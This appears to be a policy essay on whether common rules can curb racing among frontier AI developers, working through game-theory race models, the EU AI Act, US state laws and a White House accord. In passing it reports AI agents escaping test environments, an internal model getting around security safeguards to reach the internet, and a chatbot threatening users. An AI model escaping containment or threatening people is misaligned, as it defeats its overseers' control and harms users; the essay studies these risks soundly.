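Airlines, manufacturers and regulators made flying safe by studying crashes, which they could do because no crash ended aviation. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model. In March 2019, the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, and within days regulators around the world had grounded the whole fleet. The two crashes killed 346 people. The common rule protected passengers on every airline, but it came only after the same fault had contributed to both crashes.

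The 737 MAX also shows how a common standard can spread a fault. The American regulator let Boeing's staff do much of the certification work, and other countries largely relied on the American approval. AI companies do even more of their own testing than Boeing did.

Four fatal accidents a year is an excellent record for an industry with 38 million flights. If any one of those accidents could have ended civilisation, the same record would mean an average wait of three months between such accidents. Aviation is therefore good evidence that rules can make recoverable disasters rarer, but a rule against a catastrophe that ends civilisation has to work before the first one happens.

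AI developers can learn from smaller failures instead, such as the incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of test environments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes that companies tell each other about accidents and near misses and test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Several companies already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they have published few details of how this works, whereas air accident investigators usually publish their findings.

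Lessons may also go out of date faster in AI than in aviation, because an aircraft design stays in service for decades while AI companies replace their models within months. And there is no agreed test of whether an AI model will escape control, whereas engineers know how to test whether a wing will break.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

A common rule would be unnecessary if a few companies restrained themselves. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention.

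In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). The AI's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change. Its rise represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations.

There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, both face the same hazard, *λ*, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard until the safety threshold catches up.

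Firms are tempted to race because their profits depend on capability. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, which the paper calls pacing, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no hazard.

Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. If both firms start level at the threshold, each firm's future profits, measured in years of its current profit, are worth:

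pacing forever: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing forever: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Racing is worth more than pacing when *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In that case pacing can't last, because even a firm that races alone sets the frontier. It faces the same hazard as if both firms raced and earns at least as much.

A higher cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If the firm is slightly ahead, it can slow to the speed of safety and avoid the hazard until its rival catches up. It gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* by doing so, so slowing down makes sense only if *λ* is greater than that. An equilibrium is an arrangement that neither firm can gain by abandoning on its own. Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium above this higher cutoff, but between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

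Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 35%, *r* is 10% and *g* is one half. The cutoffs are then 2.5% and 20% a year. The last column applies the paper's formulas to the case where each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium when progress is visible | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Racing only | None |
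| 3% | Racing or pacing | About 4 months |
| 5% | Racing or pacing | About 21 months |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | About 5 years |
| Above 20% | Pacing only | Any delay |

At a hazard of 5%, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm, and racing only 10. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead of its rival and level with the safety threshold. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to that firm, in the example's units. If it slows down, it gets about 0.370 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing, which is less than it would have got by racing at once.

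The range of hazards in which both outcomes are possible has a width of (1 − *g*)*β*. This range widens as each firm suffers more from its rival's progress, and within it the firms may be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then gain less by racing. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

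Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. If a firm can race in secret for a time *L*, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, so the rival's threat to race in return deters it less. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time a firm can race in secret. They give the example of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models.

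Having only two developers doesn't guarantee restraint. When the risk of catastrophe is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In that case, a common rule could lead each to expect the other to hold back, and neither would have much reason to break the rule as long as each could see what the other was doing.

When the risk is low, a rule would have to force firms to act against their own interests. The public might still want one, because the firms in the model consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the harm to everyone else. In the invented example, both firms race when the risk of disaster is 2% a year, which adds up to an 18% chance within ten years.

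The model leaves out several things that matter here. It has only two firms, neither can improve safety by spending more on it, and both know how large the hazard is. The danger depends only on the more capable firm's position, so a careless firm that lags behind does not add to it. The model's figures are also illustrative, whereas *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the strength of the incentive to race.

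### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest of the current rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

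By early December the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but fined neither. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and they replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

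Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of the rules. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the EU won't apply its rules during testing, but will if a model gets out and affects the European market. On that reading, the Commission could do little to prevent an escape, though it could punish one. But KultureGeek points out that developers of the riskiest models must also reduce risks that arise during development.

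California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Most of the duties in California's law fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and take in more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's law uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue could train a frontier model and avoid most of these duties.

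Thresholds based on computation also miss efficient developers. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The European Commission can still apply its strictest duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

The US federal government relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a one-page document that commits each company to four layers of control. Each will monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee.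 The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The Accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Six companies could therefore pass six different audits. Under the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That makes the Accord closer to six separate promises than to a common rule, though the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

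The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies build their own AI models.

| Rule | Penalty | Developers it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and loss of market access | Those that stay out of the European market; for the strictest duties, most of those below 10^25 operations |
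| California | Up to $1 million per violation | Those below 10^26 operations; for most duties, those with revenue of $500 million or less |
| New York, from 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Those below either threshold |
| White House Accord | None | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer |

Even the largest of these penalties could be too small to matter. A company can lose only what it owns, so it has too little reason to avoid the worst accidents, where claims would exceed its total assets. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, suggests making a few major developers insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. The insurer could inspect them, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover dangerous projects. Payouts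 would be useless after a terminal catastrophe, but inspections beforehand might help to prevent one, if the insurer took the risk seriously despite knowing that it would never have to pay the claims.

### Pausing alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, though no law required it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

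Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" called in September for a joint slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed the call. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies supported government help with pacing. On 30 November Amodei published a sequel and announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

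Anthropic is using the time to move dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

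There is little sign that rivals matched OpenAI's pauses. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed partly paused, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. Google and Baidu released new models in November, and by late November OpenAI had a stronger public flagship model than before its pauses. A delay in training may take months to affect releases, so these releases don't prove that the pauses achieved nothing.

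Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. His company sells the chips that most developers use to train their models. Antitrust law is another obstacle, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an agreement to slow down would be legal. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage cooperation on safety, and he recommends clearer legal protection.

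Amodei now wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. He proposes risk assessments before each training run, licensed outside testers, evaluators inside the companies and a regulator that can block a dangerous release. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. Altman and Brockman don't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. They suggest measuring a model's intelligence by how well it predicts the next piece of a text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes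 that companies calculate this differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

### Developers outside the rules

Critics of regulation object that a law in Washington or Brussels doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.5% for each of nine developers, but a tenth isn't covered and stays at 5%. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.2%, and the tenth developer accounts for more than half of it. If the rule covered all ten, the chance would be 4.9%.

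But without any rule the risk would be 40.1%. The outsider's yearly risk would have to rise from 5% to about 37% to cancel the benefit of the rule. If three developers stayed outside the rule, each with a 5% risk, the total risk would be 17.2%, still less than half the risk without the rule. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the rule makes its members ten times as safe.

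The objection is stronger when developers are racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that never slows down soon catches up and sets the frontier, and then restraint by the other developers no longer reduces the hazard. A common rule therefore has to cover every developer close enough to take the lead. The three frontier developers in late November 2026 were all American, so one country's law could cover the frontier until foreign developers catch up.

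A government can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell in its market. The Commission's first two targets are both American, and the EU can ban their models much as it bans unsafe airlines from its airspace. But anyone could still download an open model from abroad.

For open weights, a rule has to apply before publication, for example by requiring safety tests. Other countries would need the same rule, or developers there could publish the models it forbids. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Brussels is interested in a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections. Without such an agreement, a national rule might only delay the release of an open model with a particular dangerous ability until a foreign developer published one.

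Amodei would apply the new duties only to companies at or near the frontier and let regulators set the threshold. A high threshold would miss open models that lag behind the leaders but can still do serious harm, while a low one would burden start-ups that might challenge the largest companies. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by basing the threshold on what a model can do rather than the size of its developer, but they would first need tests that they and the companies trust.

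## Do more rivals make each developer less careful?

The case for common rules is stronger if competition makes developers less careful. Each developer's chance of failure, *p*, would then rise with the number of developers, *n*, and the earlier examples that hold *p* at 5% would understate the risk from having many developers.

Researchers mostly study this with race models. In most of these models, one close rival is worse than none, but the models give different results when a third or a tenth company joins.

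### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published the report in 2016, and researchers have since built on it or disputed it in their own race models.

Each team's capability, or skill at building AI, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

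The number *µ* represents how much capability counts toward winning. When *µ* is small, a team can overtake a more capable one just by taking fewer precautions. This rarely works when *µ* is large, because the teams' capabilities then differ too much.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

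If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals it has. Each win it takes from a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by *e*. The gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.

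The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which make up 1/*n* of the total. In those cases its AI is now more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

risk of disaster = 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

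With *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The number of teams affects only how much a team's own carelessness can hurt it. A team with four rivals wins a fifth of the time, and the rest of the time its own corner-cutting makes no difference because another team's AI determines the outcome. Friendlier teams take fewer risks, so lowering *e* to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

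### What the teams know about each other

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A skilled team expects to win, so it has little reason to take risks, while a weak team can hope to win only by taking them. In this version of the model, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1 (complete safety), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. The table applies the formulas in "Racing to the Precipice" to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

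| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 5 | Five teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know only their own capability and *µ* is 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. With two teams, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. Since the more capable team always wins, both teams must be below 1.5, which has a 9% chance. The average risk is then one in three, for a total of 3.0%. With five teams, the cutoff rises to 3, so a team with any given capability below 3 is less careful than before. But all five teams fall below 3 only 7.8% of the time, and the average risk is then one in six, for a total of about 1.3%. More rivals make each weak team less careful, but the total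 risk falls because the winner is more likely to be capable enough that it doesn't need to take risks.

At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if *µ* is above about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging mergers.

AI companies know a good deal about each other's released models from public rankings, so the bottom row of the table probably describes them best. In that case, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, and extra teams always raise the risk because they shrink that lead. The lead averages a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth of *µ* with five.

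The table also suggests that companies would be safer knowing less about each other, since the risk is lowest when nobody knows anything. This result is fragile because the teams choose their safety level once and can't react to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, where firms can react, hidden progress makes restraint harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 working paper which found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a fierce race where cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

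### Whose carelessness causes the disaster

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the losers' carelessness harms nobody. This assumption fits a race to a single decisive invention, but it fits less well if a company well behind the leader can still release an AI model that helps someone build a weapon.

Jensen and colleagues work through both possibilities. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. Let *σ*₁ be the chance that the first developer avoids causing a disaster and *q*₁ its chance of winning, and so on for the others. The chance that the world avoids disaster is then:

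if every developer can cause one: *σ*₁ × *σ*₂ × … × *σ*ₙ

if only the winner can: *q*₁*σ*₁ + *q*₂*σ*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*σ*ₙ

Suppose a careful leader has an 80% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while its careless rival has a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk is 10.8% if only the winner can cause a disaster, but 50.5% if either developer can. These invented figures show why people who fear the least careful developer and people who watch only the leader can reach different conclusions about the same industry.

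What a government should do also depends on which developers can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues ask which developer should get cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, helping the worried developer is the safer policy. If both can cause a disaster, helping a developer that is only slightly more worried than its rival can often make things worse. A very large subsidy to one developer works in either case, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But this in effect creates a single project, with the risk of a seizure of power that Hadshar and Davidson describe.

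Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many examples on a computer, mostly with two developers, and did not prove them. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a third or fourth developer would do.

### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are more dangerous than three or more. Each developer in his model decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more competitive, but past an unknown limit it causes a catastrophe that destroys every developer. The limit is the same for all of them, so the risk depends only on the developer that gives its AI the most freedom.

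Polborn compares this to the physicists of 1942 who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Germany and the United States each had reason to want the most powerful bomb, and either could have ended life on Earth if the fear was correct. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely. A later American hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers expected because they had misjudged one form of lithium.

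All the developers in the model end up equally careless. A developer whose limits are tighter than the loosest developer's becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits. The developer most eager to win therefore determines how careless the others are, which supports the view that companies match the least careful among them.

Let *v* be the value of winning to the most eager developer, measured against a cost of 1 for the catastrophe, and let *k* measure how strongly the contest favours the most powerful AI. In Polborn's main example, the risk is:

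risk of catastrophe = 1/(1 + *n*²(1 + *v*/*n*)/((*n* − 1)*kv*))

The table uses his value of 0.1 for *v*, so even the most eager developer fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

| Developers | Risk if strength matters moderately (*k* = 3) | Risk if strength is decisive (*k* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A lone developer would win whatever it did, so it would take no risk. With two developers, making one's AI slightly more powerful has a good chance of changing who wins. With ten, the same improvement is much less likely to change who wins, but the developer would still die in any catastrophe it caused.

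This explains why Polborn disagrees with Armstrong's group. In the Armstrong group's original model without information, adding teams leaves the gain from cutting corners unchanged but reduces the expected harm to each team from its own carelessness, because a losing team's carelessness has no effect. In Polborn's model, the gain shrinks while most of the expected harm remains, because any developer can kill everyone, itself included. The effect of more rivals on how careful each developer is therefore depends partly on whether a company that is losing the race can still cause the disaster.

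Polborn's result gives only limited comfort because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that no developer values winning more than it fears the catastrophe. If the most eager developer values winning three times as much as it fears the catastrophe (*v* = 3), the worst number of developers is three. The second is that developers settle on the safest arrangement they can sustain. But they could always remain stuck in an arrangement where everyone is completely reckless, since no developer can lower the risk by being careful alone.

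The shared limit matters even more. Because all the developers fail at the same point, ten are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one equally careless developer. If each instead behaved as in the middle column but carried its risk independently, two developers would pose a total risk of 12.9% and five would pose 20.5%, even though each of the five would be more careful than each of the two.

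### Racing at a loss

Polborn later co-wrote a model in which extra competitors do make matters worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies have limited resources, so one that puts more chips and researchers into speed has fewer left for safety. In Polborn's earlier model, a company that held back lost only competitive strength. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies in the new model, a larger share of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

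Companies in the model also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only until their number passes a critical level. Beyond that level, they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a company would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

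An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Winning is worth 1 to a company, every company loses 2 in a catastrophe, and all are equally likely to win. With two companies and a 10% risk of catastrophe, each expects to gain 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2, or 0.25. With five companies and a 20% risk, each expects 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 2, a loss of 0.24. A company that dropped out would still face the danger from the other four. If its exit reduced the risk only to 18%, it would expect to lose 0.18 × 2, or 0.36, so it stays in the race. All five would be better off if nobody raced. The critical number in this example lies between two and five, but different assumptions would change it.

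*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, the "suicide region", in which competition forces companies to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. The paper argues that even the prospect of extinction would not hold them back, which is the opposite of what Waltz expected from nuclear weapons. But it also argues that well-designed liability could deter companies from releasing uncertified systems, because a company that can't tell how severe a failure would be can't assume that no one would survive to sue it.

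The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is also relevant to the charge that safety rules are a trick to protect incumbents. A company that is racing but would rather not has a selfish reason to ask for rules that slow everyone. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown could therefore be both sincere and profitable, and the profit would not show that the rules were unnecessary.

More computing power per company always brings AGI closer in this model, but it makes the outcome safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Limits on chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. But the assumption of a fixed pool of resources is doubtful over more than a few years. A new AI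 company often brings money from new investors, and chipmakers can expand production. If each entrant brings its own resources, total spending on safety could rise even as each company spends a smaller share of its resources on safety.

### Putting numbers on the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of the race between AI companies. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company reserves 5% of its computing power for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

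Going slower gives safety research more time. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to a commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys all of them.

A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. With *n* companies, the reduction it demands is:

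*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *n* because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term reflects the business a company can take from rivals. With three companies, the terms come to 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% together. Under a common rule that sets one pace for every company, no company gains on a rival, all the danger counts, and a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

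| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% for three companies is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the value of *κ* that makes three companies do so. The other rows show what follows if these assumptions are right.

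When Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan points out that his figure should be higher than theirs because it applies only if AI development goes at full speed. But if the assumed figure is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes three companies choose the assumed pace, so the model can no longer reproduce the race it is meant to explain.

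The increase from 53% to 81% is still useful because it comes entirely from each company speeding up. Gan divides the same total hazard among the companies however many there are, so if they all kept to one fixed pace, adding a company would change nothing. If each new company instead brings its own full share of hazard, the reduction a company demands before accepting a month's delay is 7.5% with two companies, peaks at 8.3% with three and returns to 7.5% with five. Beyond three, extra rivals make each company slightly more patient, but the total risk still rises because there are more companies that could fail.

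### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, the race disappears if every company immediately publishes all its discoveries about capability. The companies would then share a single frontier, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models and add to the danger from all of them, so each company would take the full danger into account rather than a fraction of it. Companies would voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule would set.

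But companies are unlikely to publish everything immediately. A company that delayed publication by a few months would regain a lead for that long, and research it kept private would revive the race. Foreign rivals could also read the published findings. The model covers only AI that escapes control, not people who could misuse what the companies published. Releasing finished weights while keeping the training methods secret, as companies often do, would bring much of the danger of openness without removing the reason to race.

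Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule that binds all three. If one company cut its spending on capability to the level of the rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from the common rule. A milder cut to 10% by one company would lower the risk to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made it.

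UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. This is partly consistent with Gan's model, in which rivals also slow down when one company almost stops. But in Gan's model, their response to a small amount of restraint depends on the number of companies. They slow down only if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times what each company would have without it. With two companies, any prize is enough, but with three it must be worth more than 3 times as much, and with five more than 15 times. When there are many companies, modest restraint by one may therefore encourage the others to speed up.

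Gan expects the White House Accord not to slow the race, because it limits nobody's speed and leaves each company with as much to gain from going faster. Its audits might still make companies spend more on safety. If all three companies raised their safety spending from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, even though they would also race faster. Gan stresses how much higher this is than the 4% that a common rule on speed would give with the same safety spending. The fall to 54% is still about as large an improvement as removing one of the three companies. The model doesn't cover how well audits work, so it can't be used to predict whether the Accord's audits would produce anything like a fivefold increase in safety spending.

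Gan's model also doesn't show companies neglecting safety research, because it fixes the amount of that research in advance. In the model, a careless company is one that goes too fast.

### What companies have done

Evidence about real companies is much scarcer than theory. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within days the search engine's chatbot was threatening users. The episode shows a company hurrying to challenge Google, though the harm was slight and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot.

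The most direct report of shorter testing came in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months before its release in 2023. People familiar with the process blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the shorter time alone doesn't show whether the tests got worse.

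Companies have been more open about loosening their commitments. Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour when it dropped its unconditional safety promise in February 2026. OpenAI had revised its safety framework in April 2025 to allow itself weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. These are the clearest cases of rivalry affecting safety policy, because the companies themselves made the connection. They show what the companies were prepared to do, but the companies may not have done it.

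The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Trout thinks competition is already driving "a race to the bottom" on research into catastrophic risks, with companies planning to deal with them when they arise. He adds that start-ups have to grow quickly to keep their investors, so even one with a very high valuation may feel its survival is at stake. Trout has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes, compulsory insurance.

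Older industries provide better-documented failures. Hendrycks and colleagues quote a former president of Ford who liked to say that "safety doesn't sell". They also describe how Boeing rushed out a more fuel-efficient aircraft, the 737 MAX, to compete with Airbus. Because Airbus was Boeing's only large competitor, the case is good evidence that a close rival can make a company careless, but it doesn't show that more rivals would have made it worse. The same is true of the wartime race for the atomic bomb.

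Some evidence from AI suggests that more rivals don't always make developers less careful. A dozen companies have published safety frameworks, most after competition had become intense, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether such voluntary measures work in the long term. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that developers can hold back despite competition, though OpenAI's later progress suggests that its own pauses may not have slowed it much.

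Choosing between the models would require knowing how testing changes with the number of close rivals, which nobody has shown. This would be difficult to study because the number of frontier developers can change within weeks, too quickly for companies to adjust their testing each time. Over longer periods, AI systems become more capable and testing methods improve, so a change in testing could have several causes.

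Competition can also reward safety when customers can see it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. A business can notice if its AI agent deletes files or leaks data, and switch to a competitor. But it can't easily tell whether the developer has reduced a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Developers competing for customers may therefore put more effort into preventing everyday failures while neglecting the rare ones that could become catastrophes.

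## Do developers fail separately or together?

An extra developer adds a separate chance of catastrophe only if it would fail for different reasons from the others. Developers can also help more by checking one another if they make different mistakes. Suppose a company's tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and a rival's tests also miss one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both. If the rival misses half of the models that the company missed, one in twenty gets past both.

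### What developers have in common

AI developers use similar training methods and train their models on much of the same public text. A flaw in a method they all use would give their models the same weakness. Any of the models could fail in circumstances that exposed it, though not necessarily at the same time.

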